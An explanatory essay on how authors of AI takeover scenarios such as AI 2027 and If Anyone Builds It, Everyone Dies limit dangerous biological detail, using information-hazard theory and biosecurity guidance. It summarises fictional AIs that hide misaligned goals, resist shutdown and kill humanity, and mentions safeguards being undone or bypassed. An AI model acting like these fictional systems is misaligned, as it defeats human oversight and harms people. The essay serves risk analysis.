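# How authors of AI takeover scenarios limit dangerous detail

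## AI takeover scenarios and why their authors may leave out detail

An AI takeover scenario is a narrative or forecast in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its wishes. Some are short stories and others are dated forecasts with charts and footnotes, but most follow a similar outline. A company trains an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers intended (researchers call such a system misaligned). The system conceals the difference while people give it more work and authority, and by the time they understand what has happened, they can no longer switch it off. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Steckler calls versions of this story common and names the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman among those who have told one. He doubts, however, that AI could overthrow governments by force.

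Most of the authors work in AI safety or forecasting and write for both colleagues and the public. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, for example, came with a plan to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, an appeal to fellow forecasters. It also reached millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. Authors who want legislators and voters to read a scenario cannot control who else reads it.

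AI takeover scenarios predate the current wave. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano described in general terms how people might lose control to systems that pursue the wrong goals. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky argued in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" that a large enough population of AI systems could overpower humanity even if none was much smarter than a person. Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", from the same year, is a short story with many links to machine learning research.

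### The scenarios

In February 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* on his own blog, in a personal capacity. It tells the story of U3, a model that turns against the company that built it. Clymer does not offer the story as a prediction and says he expects real progress to be slower and easier to control, but he finds it "disturbingly plausible" and calls it his worst nightmare.

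*AI 2027* followed on 3 April 2025. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, calls itself a small research nonprofit in *Our first project*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material in a livelier style. The scenario is published as a website and follows an invented company called OpenBrain month by month. In October 2027 a committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that OpenBrain's own safety researchers suspect of working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by 2030 an AI that carries on Agent-4's aims has killed almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending humans remain in control. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and drew on about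 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It is an argument for general readers, and its second part tells the story of an AI called Sable that causes human extinction. The book was an instant bestseller. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's name on the forum LessWrong) and Sabien (2026) list admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and recall that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in the chambers of Congress.

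*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* that changes two of its assumptions. In Veld's version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. Veld keeps the original dates because changing too much at once would make the two scenarios harder to compare. He wrote the scenario, which is about 6,000 words long, in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the AI Futures Project published it on its blog on 11 January 2026.

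*I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (joec, 2026), a story posted to LessWrong in October with a 55-minute reading time, begins after the takeover. A teenager dreading his college applications picks up his phone and finds a courteous message from an AI, saying that it controls every internet-connected device on Earth and is now responsible for the planet. Starting there lets the author put off explaining how the AI took over.

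The other, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the agreement and predicts only its effects. Although it is not a takeover scenario, it belongs in the comparison because much the same team wrote it, in similar detail but with a much more hopeful plot.

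Some of the same people influenced several of these scenarios. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, Larsen and Greenblatt for conversations that inspired his story. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped shape Veld's scenario, and Greenblatt commented on it. All four also co-wrote *AI 2040*. If several scenarios handle a sensitive subject in the same way, their authors may have reached the same judgement separately, but it is equally possible that they talked to each other.

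### Information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), supplied the terms that people in this field use for dangerous detail. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. Three of his types matter most here, and children hunting for their Christmas presents can serve as a harmless example of them.

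A data hazard comes from specific data. If parents have hidden presents in the house, a note that reads "blue suitcase, behind the boiler" is a data hazard, because a child who reads it needs no other information to find them. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An older cousin might remark that parents buy presents weeks ahead, so the presents must already be somewhere in the house. The cousin doesn't know where they are, but the children can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something people already know about or could easily find. If a parent announces that nobody may go into the garage this week, the children learn to look in a place they already knew about.

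Attention hazards are the least intuitive of these, and probably the most awkward for authors. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless methods, most of them poor, and anyone who singles out the potent ones has done part of that search. So the fact that information is already public doesn't fully justify including it. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire too, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

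He also lists evocation hazards, in which a vivid telling stirs up states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not. Scenario authors mostly try to write vividly, so the category fits their work better than it fits technical reports.

*What are information hazards?*, Convergence Analysis' 2020 summary of Bostrom's paper, stresses two limits on the definition: it covers only true information, and a hazard is a risk that may never turn into harm. A fictional plan that could not work is therefore not strictly an information hazard, however alarming it sounds. But an author without specialist training may be unable to tell whether a plan would work, and a story with an impossible plot can still contain a true and useful sentence or direct attention to a real weakness.

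Bostrom names these harms but does not try to settle how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. An author still has to weigh each detail.

### Five levels of specificity

Comparing scenarios also requires a way to describe how much a reader learns from a passage. The scale below, created for this reference, runs from 0 to 4 and uses an invented bank robbery as its example.

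| Level | What the passage gives | The robbery at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outcome only | The gang emptied the bank. |
| 1 | Class of means | The gang emptied the bank by trickery. |
| 2 | Properties or effects | The trick went so smoothly that the staff held the door open, and nobody missed the money until Monday. |
| 3 | Named mechanism | The gang came dressed as carpet cleaners and carried the money out inside a rolled-up carpet. |
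| 4 | Quantities or ordered steps | Three robbers arrived at ten past nine, rolled up the red carpet first and the green one second, and left with forty kilos of coins in the green one. |

The levels measure how detailed a sentence is, not how dangerous it is. *AI 2027* includes the level 4 detail that 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, but it is hard to see how this could help anyone do harm. A level 1 sentence could be hazardous if it named a class of means that nobody had thought of.

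Bostrom's data hazards occur mostly at levels 3 and 4 of the scale, because those levels add specific data. His idea and attention hazards can arise as low as level 1. An author who cuts a passage from level 4 to level 1 has therefore probably dealt with the data hazards, but may not have reduced the idea and attention hazards.

It also makes more sense to rate passages than whole works, because the level of detail varies within a work. *AI 2027* gives monthly figures for computing power, revenue, electricity use and the pace of research, but its race ending takes only two sentences to describe the AI killing almost all of humanity.

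### The case for detail

An author worried about hazards could stay at level 0 throughout. The AI Futures Project rejects that option more explicitly than anyone else. It complains that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and tries to be as concrete and quantitative as it can. When it launched *AI 2027*, it explained that the whole point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia". Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) repeated that sentence almost word for word when they launched *AI 2040*.

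The commitment is hardest to keep just before the story splits. By then the AI systems in *AI 2027* are better than the best humans in most domains, and the authors compare guessing their strategy to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. A weak player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move, so the authors could have written only that a superior intelligence finds some way to win. They considered this and refused because "much of the value of our project would be lost".

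By their account, leaving out the detail would partly mean losing knowledge. Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and running the tabletop exercises forced them to be far more concrete than people usually are in such discussions. Concrete predictions also let others check, years later, who was right. *AI 2040* adds a related argument, which it calls scenario scrutiny. It suggests that people who try to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds will often find that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or has worse side effects. On this view, readers benefit from the detail even if they skip it, because writing it made the author test the policy.

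Clymer faced the same choice and wrote about it in his story. Partway through, he breaks off to complain about how hard it is to write superhuman characters. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and was trying to invent a weapons programme for a superhuman AI. He already thought the AI's advantage left humanity "predictably toast", but an appeal to a "superintelligence of the gaps" did not satisfy him. He went on because part of him would not believe the outcome until he could picture it happening. In this aside, he worries that experts would see through his inventions but does not mention the risk that someone might use them.

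Yudkowsky and Soares place less value on detail. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that every detail in a story about the future is an opportunity for the story to be wrong. They expect the real future to be full of strange contingencies that would seem implausible in a story, so they describe their own as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Sable, the story's AI, chooses among many options more or less arbitrarily because, in their view, almost all of them lead to the same end. Their case rests on the abstract arguments in the first part of the book, and the story is for readers who find the danger more real once they can imagine a particular path. An author who thinks this way loses fairly little by leaving out a mechanism, whereas the AI Futures Project loses more because it wants readers to be able to check its steps.

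Sceptical readers want more detail. Kaveh (2026), who writes as a physicist and science fiction author in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". His main example is *AI 2027*. He rejects the comparison with chess, where a stronger player wins by some route and nobody needs to know which. In the physical world, he argues, materials take time to move and preparations can be discovered, so whether the AI wins depends on how it tries. Saying that it would find a way assumes what he disputes.

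Kaveh's objection is strong, and it puts the author in a difficult position. He wants detail on how an AI could physically overpower billions of people, so more figures on computing power or corporate politics would not answer him. But a convincing account of this would also be the most useful detail to someone who wanted to hurt people. A vague reply would not answer the objection, and a full one might have to include material that the author has good reason to withhold.

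A passage may be vague for reasons other than caution. Clymer lacked the expertise, the AI Futures Project was guessing at the plans of an AI smarter than its authors, and Yudkowsky and Soares expected extra details to be wrong and to distract. Any of these reasons could produce the same short, vague passage as a deliberate decision to withhold something dangerous, and a reader cannot tell which it was unless the author explains.

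## Deciding which details to withhold

Biosecurity researchers were arguing about what to publish long before anyone wrote *AI 2027*, and an author of a takeover scenario can borrow most of a procedure from two of their texts. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) is the more practical one. Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote the May 2024 version for people who lead or attend an introductory course on pandemics, and they describe it as a work in progress with no official standing. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) is a journal article about scientific research.

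Neither text is about fiction, and the fit is imperfect. Someone in a discussion group can change the subject when the talk turns dangerous, but a published story stays published. Scientists also have findings that other scientists need, which storytellers seldom do. With some adaptation, though, an author can put five questions to any one detail in a draft:

1. Is it already widely known?
2. Who could use it to do harm?
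3. Would it help the people who defend against that harm?
4. Does the story need it?
5. Could a historical example or a black-box description (one that says what a weapon does and nothing about how it works or is made) replace it?

Nonlinear, an organisation that set out to launch new projects for the long-term future, collected notes on this debate. The notes suggest that an author first estimate a detail's "potency", meaning how many people it could affect, how badly and for how long. Most sentences in a takeover scenario can't hurt anyone, so the author can concentrate on the few that might.

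### Who knows it and who could use it

A detail can be public without being widely known. Lewis and colleagues consider information highly risky only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. Nonlinear warns against assuming that everyone else knows what you know, and gives the example of the poisoning of Tylenol capsules. People could have tampered with the painkiller long before, but the cases came all at once when the idea got publicity.

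The horsepox controversy is closer to what a scenario author does. Scientists rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, and published their methods in a technical paper. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argues that media coverage then spelled out the implications and spread the hazardous information efficiently. A scenario author who summarizes a specialist paper in plain language for a large audience could spread hazardous information in the same way.

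Even a general statement can reveal too much. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, told an associate that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce. Those warnings drew the group's attention even though they were only at level 1 of the specificity scale, a class of means. The guidance still allows many general facts, but not particulars. For example, newcomers may discuss the fact that some DNA suppliers screen their orders poorly, but a list of those suppliers would be a hazard.

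Experts may disagree about whether the same material is dangerous. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on transcripts that scientists shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had tested a chatbot for its maker, asked the newspaper to leave out a pathogen's name and other specifics. Kevin Esvelt, who wrote the horsepox article, gave reporters some transcripts and withheld others as too dangerous. Google replied that its biologists had found the material from its own model to be public and harmless. Both sides may be right about the facts, since a chatbot can assemble public information that few people would have collected themselves.

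How dangerous a fact is also depends on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues think an easily discovered fact is fairly safe to share if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, such as states, because they probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might never discover the same fact on their own. A scenario with millions of readers may reach some of these people, so its author can't justify including a detail by arguing that any competent attacker would have thought of it anyway.

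Many attacks also need several pieces of information, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. For the robbers who carried money out of a bank in a rolled-up carpet, the hard part may have been the vault. If so, an author could describe the carpet at any length without helping anyone, but one accurate sentence about the vault might give a real gang the only information it lacked. An author without training may not know which piece is the hardest to find. Lewis and colleagues usually treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it.

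Potential misusers also include trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Such scientists may already know most of what they would need.

### Defenders and the plot

Withholding details can hinder people who are developing defences. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they obtained permission to publish without its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues note that this severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins, so the secrecy had probably delayed the discovery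 of a mistake.

Dangerous details in a takeover scenario rarely help defenders, since few of its readers develop countermeasures such as antitoxins. An author who finds a real weakness can tell the people able to fix it and leave it out of the story. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept this kind of limited disclosure, but they doubt that wider disclosure helps much in biology, because biological weaknesses are often far harder to patch than software. Many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and better protective equipment, also work against a wide range of threats, so an author can recommend them without describing a particular threat.

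Biosecurity guidance doesn't help writers decide which details a plot needs. One practical test is to delete a detail and see which claim loses its support. For example, a scene in which officials learn of an outbreak too late depends on how fast the disease spreads, but usually not on which disease it is.

If the passage needs something in place of the withheld detail, the guidance suggests a well-known historical case, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza or the Soviet biological weapons programme. It also permits an imaginary respiratory virus, "SARS-CoV-X", with a 99% fatality rate and the contagiousness of measles, as long as nobody speculates about the underlying biology. Both substitutes are weak in an extinction story. No historical epidemic has come close to killing everyone, and the imaginary virus is deadly only because the author says so, which is roughly Kaveh's complaint.

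### The cost of publishing early

Bakerlee and Alexanian use an admittedly contrived example to show how much risk a single disclosure could add. Suppose a design for a new biological weapon represents 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody publishes it now, other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, so the world is exposed to it for 20 of the 30 years. If someone publishes it today, the exposure lasts all 30 years, or 1.5 times as long. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to exposure, 5% becomes 7.5%. They conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk of a global biological catastrophe.

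The arithmetic works if 5% is the probability that the design causes a catastrophe during its 20 years of exposure. Each year then contributes 0.25 percentage points, and ten extra years add 2.5. But the guidance says the design represents 5% *of* catastrophic biological risk, which most readers would take to mean a share of the total. In that case, the result depends on how large the total is. The table assumes a total risk of 10% only for illustration.

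| | 5% is a probability | 5% is a share of a 10% total |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the design with 20 years of exposure | 5% | 0.5% |
| Risk from the design with 30 years of exposure | 7.5% | 0.75% |
| Added by publishing now | 2.5 points | 0.25 points |

If 5% is a share of the total risk of a global catastrophe, publication adds 2.5 percentage points only when catastrophe is already certain. If the total risk is 10%, publication adds a quarter of a point. That is still a lot for a global catastrophe, so the argument still holds, but the added risk is a tenth of the original figure.

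Both columns also assume that every year of exposure is equally dangerous. Publishing now adds the first ten years of the period, so it matters whether the danger comes early or late. With the risk from the later 20 years held at 5%, the first ten years add only about 0.6 percentage points if the annual risk starts at zero and climbs steadily as biotechnology gets cheaper. They add 6.25 points if the annual risk instead falls steadily to zero over the 30 years as defences improve. Assuming a constant annual risk therefore matters about as much as the ambiguity over the 5%.

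The example also leaves out any benefit from publishing. Thirty years at two thirds of the annual risk carry the same total risk as 20 years at the full annual risk, so publishing would be safer if the early warning let defenders cut the annual risk by more than a third. Bakerlee and Alexanian would presumably answer that defenders rarely manage this in biology.

No scenario author could fill in these numbers for a real detail, and a sentence in a story seldom amounts to a complete weapon design. The example is still useful because it treats withholding a detail as a way to delay its release. An author who expects someone else to publish the detail eventually may be right and still have a reason to wait. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that even simple ideas can take surprisingly long to be rediscovered. Darwin discovered natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, yet the idea was simple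 enough that Thomas Henry Huxley, on hearing of it, called himself extremely stupid for not having thought of it.

### The case against secrecy

Some people who work in biosecurity think this caution does serious damage, mainly because outsiders can't assess claims they aren't allowed to see. For example, an advocate might ask a government to stockpile powered respirators against an engineered pandemic. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, and the equipment lasts only about five years. Officials would reasonably ask what kind of pandemic could justify the expense and whether respirators would work against it. If the advocate replies that the details are too dangerous to share, the officials have to take the argument on trust or reject it, and they may start to suspect there is no good argument.

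Experienced people disagree about what is hazardous, and they can't easily explain a judgement to newcomers without repeating the information behind it. Junior researchers therefore learn to defer. They settle on a short list of approved ideas without finding out why others are missing, so errors by senior people can last a long time. One of the pieces that Nonlinear summarises concludes that ideas kept secret and safe from criticism are likely to be pretty bad, and the botulinum case fits that description.

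Bakerlee and Alexanian concede nearly all of this. Their reply to the objection that such norms are awful for people's understanding of the problem begins, "Agreed, it's awful." But they maintain that the loss is smaller than it looks, because decisions about priorities rarely depend on the mechanism of a speculative threat. They say they base their own priorities mostly on historical weapons programmes and well-known experiments. They also limit the advice to beginners and accept that the balance changes for people in a strong position to use the information. Their list of topics that seem safe to discuss partly addresses the newcomers' problem.

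There are options between publishing a detail and withholding it. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) recommend repositories that vet people before giving them access to risky data or methods, and redacted or simulated data where researchers can't share the original. They admit that such controls may obstruct honest researchers without stopping misuse. A scenario author could similarly let a few specialists read a fuller version, although ordinary readers would then have to trust the specialists.

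The reply is more convincing for pandemic policy than for takeover scenarios. An advocate of respirators can argue much of the case from the 1918 influenza, but no AI has ever seized a country, and the sceptics doubt the mechanism itself. Withholding details therefore makes a takeover scenario less persuasive than it would make an argument for respirators. But publishing the details could do at least as much harm, and a story can warn people about loss of control without settling every sceptic's doubts about biology. The case for leaving out a potent detail about weapons still seems stronger than the case for including it.

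### When AI models already have the knowledge

The calculation depends on a withheld detail staying obscure for years. Public AI models may shorten that time, because people can ask them for the missing step.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring evidence. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model producing a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Written instructions, whether from a chatbot or a story, apparently leave most novices far from success.

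That result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong ones in their last attempt. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, so lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes.

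On biology tasks that need only a computer, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Researchers also disagree about how much the need for hands-on experience protects against misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models from 2024 could already give accurate guidance and that relying on unwritten know-how as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, distinguish basic laboratory techniques, which a novice can learn in weeks, from the expert judgement needed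 to solve unfamiliar problems, which takes years. An author who assumes that no amateur could act on a detail may therefore be wrong if it requires only basic techniques.

*ReproBAIT*, by Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing whether withholding details works. They asked AI coding agents to rebuild three published AI tools for biology, giving some agents the full paper and others only its abstract. All the agents had training data and 12 hours of computing time, but no internet access. Working from the abstract alone, all four AI models matched one tool's score on the main measure, even though its developers had never released its code. The full paper gave them no advantage. On a second tool, which designs proteins, the best model averaged 101% of the original's score with the abstract and 109.5% with the paper. No agent clearly reproduced the third and most complex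 tool.

The experiment measured only selected functions, and the models may have remembered some of the published work from their training. It also tested only software tools, with no laboratory work. Even so, an average attempt cost between about $13 and $31, and for two of the three tools a summary was nearly as useful as the full account. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that such agents could help people build or modify harmful biological tools. If an author cuts a passage from level 4 to level 2, an agent may be able to restore the missing detail.

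AI models seem to be best at supplying details that people have already written down. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, SecureBio found that models matched or beat human experts on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks requiring creativity. If so, withholding standard details now achieves less, though it may still help a good deal to withhold new ideas.

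In the worked example, suppose that AI models would make the design common knowledge in two years instead of ten. If the 5% is read as a probability and the annual risk stays at 0.25 percentage points, publishing today would add 0.5 points of risk instead of 2.5. But AI may also help more people act on a design they know about. If that doubled the annual risk, publishing would add 1 point. On these figures, the case for withholding is weaker but doesn't disappear.

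Relman told The New York Times that the chatbot was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. This suggests that a chatbot can supply a dangerous idea the user hasn't asked about, as well as the details. If so, withholding information protects less, whether an author leaves out the general idea or only the specifics.

### Scenarios that nobody published

Some people go through a process like this and publish nothing. In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter complained that most writing on the subject is less persuasive because it glosses over how an AI would kill everyone. The commenter had a few very specific scenarios that seemed quite plausible, but had hesitated to share them for fear of making them more likely. They asked when the benefit of convincing people would outweigh that risk.

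One commenter in the discussion urged openness, arguing that the governments and companies able to carry out such plans have surely thought of them already, that almost no one else could carry them out, and that public alarm might lead to legislation. The first point is the argument about sophisticated attackers. Its weakness, as Lewis and colleagues point out, is that less capable people may pick up an idea they would not have had themselves. The point about legislation is stronger, but a scenario can alarm the public without being specific enough to carry out.

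Nobody knows how many such scenarios exist, which makes the published ones a biased sample of authors' choices. Their authors either thought the material safe enough to release or, like Clymer, lacked the expertise to write anything very dangerous. An author who decided that the only convincing version was too hazardous to print doesn't appear in the sample. Nonlinear's notes describe the same problem with attempts at censorship, where "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator" because only the failed attempts become widely known.

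The vagueness of published scenarios is therefore poor evidence that no detailed and convincing scenario exists. Secret scenarios don't count for much in an argument either, because nobody can check whether they would work. The commenter's scenarios might be as alarming as the commenter believes, or they might fail the first time a specialist reads them, as the claims about the botulinum toxin failed once other laboratories had samples.

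## Describing weapons without saying how they work

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project describes the killing of almost everyone on Earth in fewer than 60 words. By mid-2030, robots and factories have spread across much of the planet, and an AI called Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are in its way. It releases biological weapons in major cities, lets them quietly infect almost everyone, and then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines. The scenario gives the number of weapons but doesn't identify the organisms or explain how the AI made them or what they do inside the body.

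That puts the passage at level 2 of the specificity scale, properties or effects. It does contain a number and a sequence of events, and quantities and ordered steps belong to level 4, but these details tell the reader nothing about how to make the weapons. The sequence is mostly one of effects, like the level 2 example of a bank robbery that went unnoticed until Monday. The trigger is harder to rate. The passage gives the general kind of trigger, which a strict reader could rate at level 3, but it names no substance, and the weapons are imaginary.

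*AI 2027* has long footnotes, but the one attached to this paragraph adds nothing about the weapons. It concerns the robots that scan the victims' brains for possible revival, and suggests that "arguably" only a few people actually died.

AI 2027 gives much more detail on other subjects. It explains in seven numbered stages how Agent-4 came to have its goals, and a text box compares the robot economy's possible growth rate with those of car factories, insects and bacteria. A reader who doubts the biology therefore has only two sentences to examine, far fewer than the scenario devotes to AI training.

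### The weapon in the happier ending

*AI 2027* describes a biological weapon most specifically in its slowdown ending, in which humanity survives. In February 2028, OpenBrain's staff ask a model called Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans for making and releasing an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. The AI Futures Project doesn't describe the plans, but it names the class of organism and links to an encyclopedia article about it, which makes the passage level 3.

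Readers thus learn more about a weapon that an AI only proposes than about the ones that kill almost everybody. The authors don't explain why. Scientists had already warned publicly about this class of organism, so the authors may have thought that repeating its name would do no harm. Naming a threat also makes a test result more convincing. They don't seem to have had a rule against naming biological threats.

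AI 2027 also mentions biological weapons several times before either ending. In the chapter on late 2025, Agent-1 could help terrorists design them, and in October 2027 a leaked memo leads to newspaper reports of the danger. These mentions are level 1. They prepare the reader for the attack in 2030 and help explain why nobody in the story expects it. By December 2027 the public has heard many warnings about AI-enabled biological weapons, none of which has come true, and has stopped listening.

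A passage set in July 2027 is harder to rate. Outside evaluators test a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, and find it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. The government thinks that terrorists who obtained the model would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The passage names no pathogen, so its description of the weapon is at level 1. But the text and a footnote outline how the evaluators undid one of the developer's precautions, which is level 3. AI researchers would already know the technique, but a check for biological detail alone would miss the passage's most specific sentence.

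### Clymer's laboratory

Clymer gives more detail than the AI Futures Project. He names a class of organism and then a particular genus, and explains why such organisms spread well and why people would have no resistance. He describes the laboratories where U3 develops the weapon, including their safety rating and main equipment. He also mentions an animal test, two technical milestones and how long each took, and the number of airports from which the weapon spreads. The organism is at level 3, and the programme as a whole reaches level 4.

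Clymer says what each milestone on this alarming-looking list achieves but not how to achieve it, so the list gives no method for its hardest steps. U3 reaches the milestones through enormous simulations and an intuition for molecules that no human has. The organism also doesn't exist, and Clymer mentions that in 2024 researchers thought it was at least a decade away.

U3 releases other pathogens at the same time. Clymer describes these only by the properties U3 wants to vary, such as how deadly they are and how fast they spread. This is level 2 detail, a few sentences away from the level 4 description of the main weapon. The plot doesn't seem to require more detail about the main weapon than about the others.

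Some of his precise details are also inconsistent. The incident that starts a war between the United States and China happens in July 2026, but the outbreak two weeks into the war is dated June 2026. The slip is harmless, but it shows that a writer can give specific details without working them out carefully, and he may have done the same with the biology.

Clymer writes that while working on this part he clicked through "spooky bioweapon cookbooks", typing and deleting, but he doesn't say what he deleted. He says he knows little about biology, yet he wrote the most detailed weapon passage. The two facts could be connected, because an author who can't invent a believable weapon can borrow one from published warnings. Borrowed details are more likely to be true than invented ones, and only true information can be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, so an author's lack of expertise protects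 readers less than one might expect.

### Sable's virus

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that summary, Sable first gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it becomes a true superintelligence and invents microscopic machines that let it take over the planet.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the virus causes a mild illness like a cold and then, about a month later, 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight of the 12 and are in short supply. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of the book, calls the disease "mega-cancer". All of this describes effects, so the virus is at level 2. The study guide also includes one loose phrase about how the virus acts on the body, which comes close to level 3 but is too general to identify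 a method. These ratings are based on summaries, and the book's own wording could be a little more or less specific.

The story becomes very precise when it describes the string of accidents that spreads the virus. A security monitor is distracted, a researcher blames the first symptoms on stress, and some neighbours play the bagpipes because an AI cult has dared them to. These details are as specific as anything in Clymer's laboratory and make the event seem real, but they don't make the weapon any clearer, and nobody could use them to start a pandemic. Other authors who want a vivid scene but worry about hazards could copy this approach.

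The virus also advances the plot in an unusual way, by making people more dependent on AI as they use small versions of Sable to design personalised cures for the sick. The disease therefore doesn't need to kill everyone, but it does have to be widespread and treatable only with a great deal of computation. Yudkowsky and Soares can establish both points without any virology.

Kraus finds parts of the story implausible, but his objections don't depend on virology either. He doubts that a plague could last for years without anybody suspecting an AI, and he points out that better security at biology laboratories might have stopped it.

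### Weapons that nobody uses

In Veld's scenario the biological weapons never leave storage. Agent-4 runs thousands of simulations to compare how deadly and transmissible various candidates would be, then has a few terrorist groups begin making the most potent viruses. Veld doesn't name a virus or describe any laboratory work. The passage is barely at level 2, since he mentions which properties the AI compares but gives no values for them.

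Veld can be this brief because the weapons serve as a threat. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally think a takeover has only a 10% chance of success, and they use their arsenal to bargain for a share of outer space. Elara-3, the AI on the American side, must believe the arsenal is dangerous, but Veld doesn't need to show it in use. If the weapons killed everyone, readers would be likely to ask how, a question that a scenario about bargaining can mostly avoid.

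In his commentary, Veld makes the general argument without mentioning any weapon. He divides conflict into domains, such as biological, cyber and psychological, and asks whether attack or defence is easier in each. If attack is easier in even one important domain, an AI willing to cause harm can concentrate on it. This argument needs only level 1, and it may be more useful to a policymaker than the story's viruses because it directs attention to where defence is weak.

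Karnofsky's 2022 essay argues from the number of AI systems, so it doesn't depend on a particular weapon. The links in Gwern's short story mostly lead to material about AI. joec's story opens after the takeover, so it doesn't have to begin with a weapon.

### Black-box descriptions

Most of these passages describe a weapon by a few outward properties, such as a delay or a death rate, and leave out the biology. Even Clymer does this where his story needs a scientific breakthrough.

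The properties are rarely arbitrary. Each one tends to answer an objection that a sceptical reader might raise:

| Objection | Property that answers it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| People would notice the outbreak and isolate themselves. | The infection is silent or mild at first. | *AI 2027*, the Sable story |
| Doctors would treat it. | Existing medicines are too scarce or cover only some of the illnesses. | The Sable story |
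| Survivors would fight back. | Death comes within hours. | *AI 2027* |
| Some people would have resistance. | Nobody has immunity. | Clymer |

This makes black-box descriptions efficient, but it doesn't answer Kaveh's complaint about vague extinction scenarios. The passage will seem coherent to readers who already accept that a superintelligence could design such a disease, but it gives doubters no new reason to accept that.

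Readers can still debate some aspects of a weapon when a scenario doesn't explain how it works. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) answered the extinction passage by pointing to technologies already under development, without knowing which organisms the authors had in mind.

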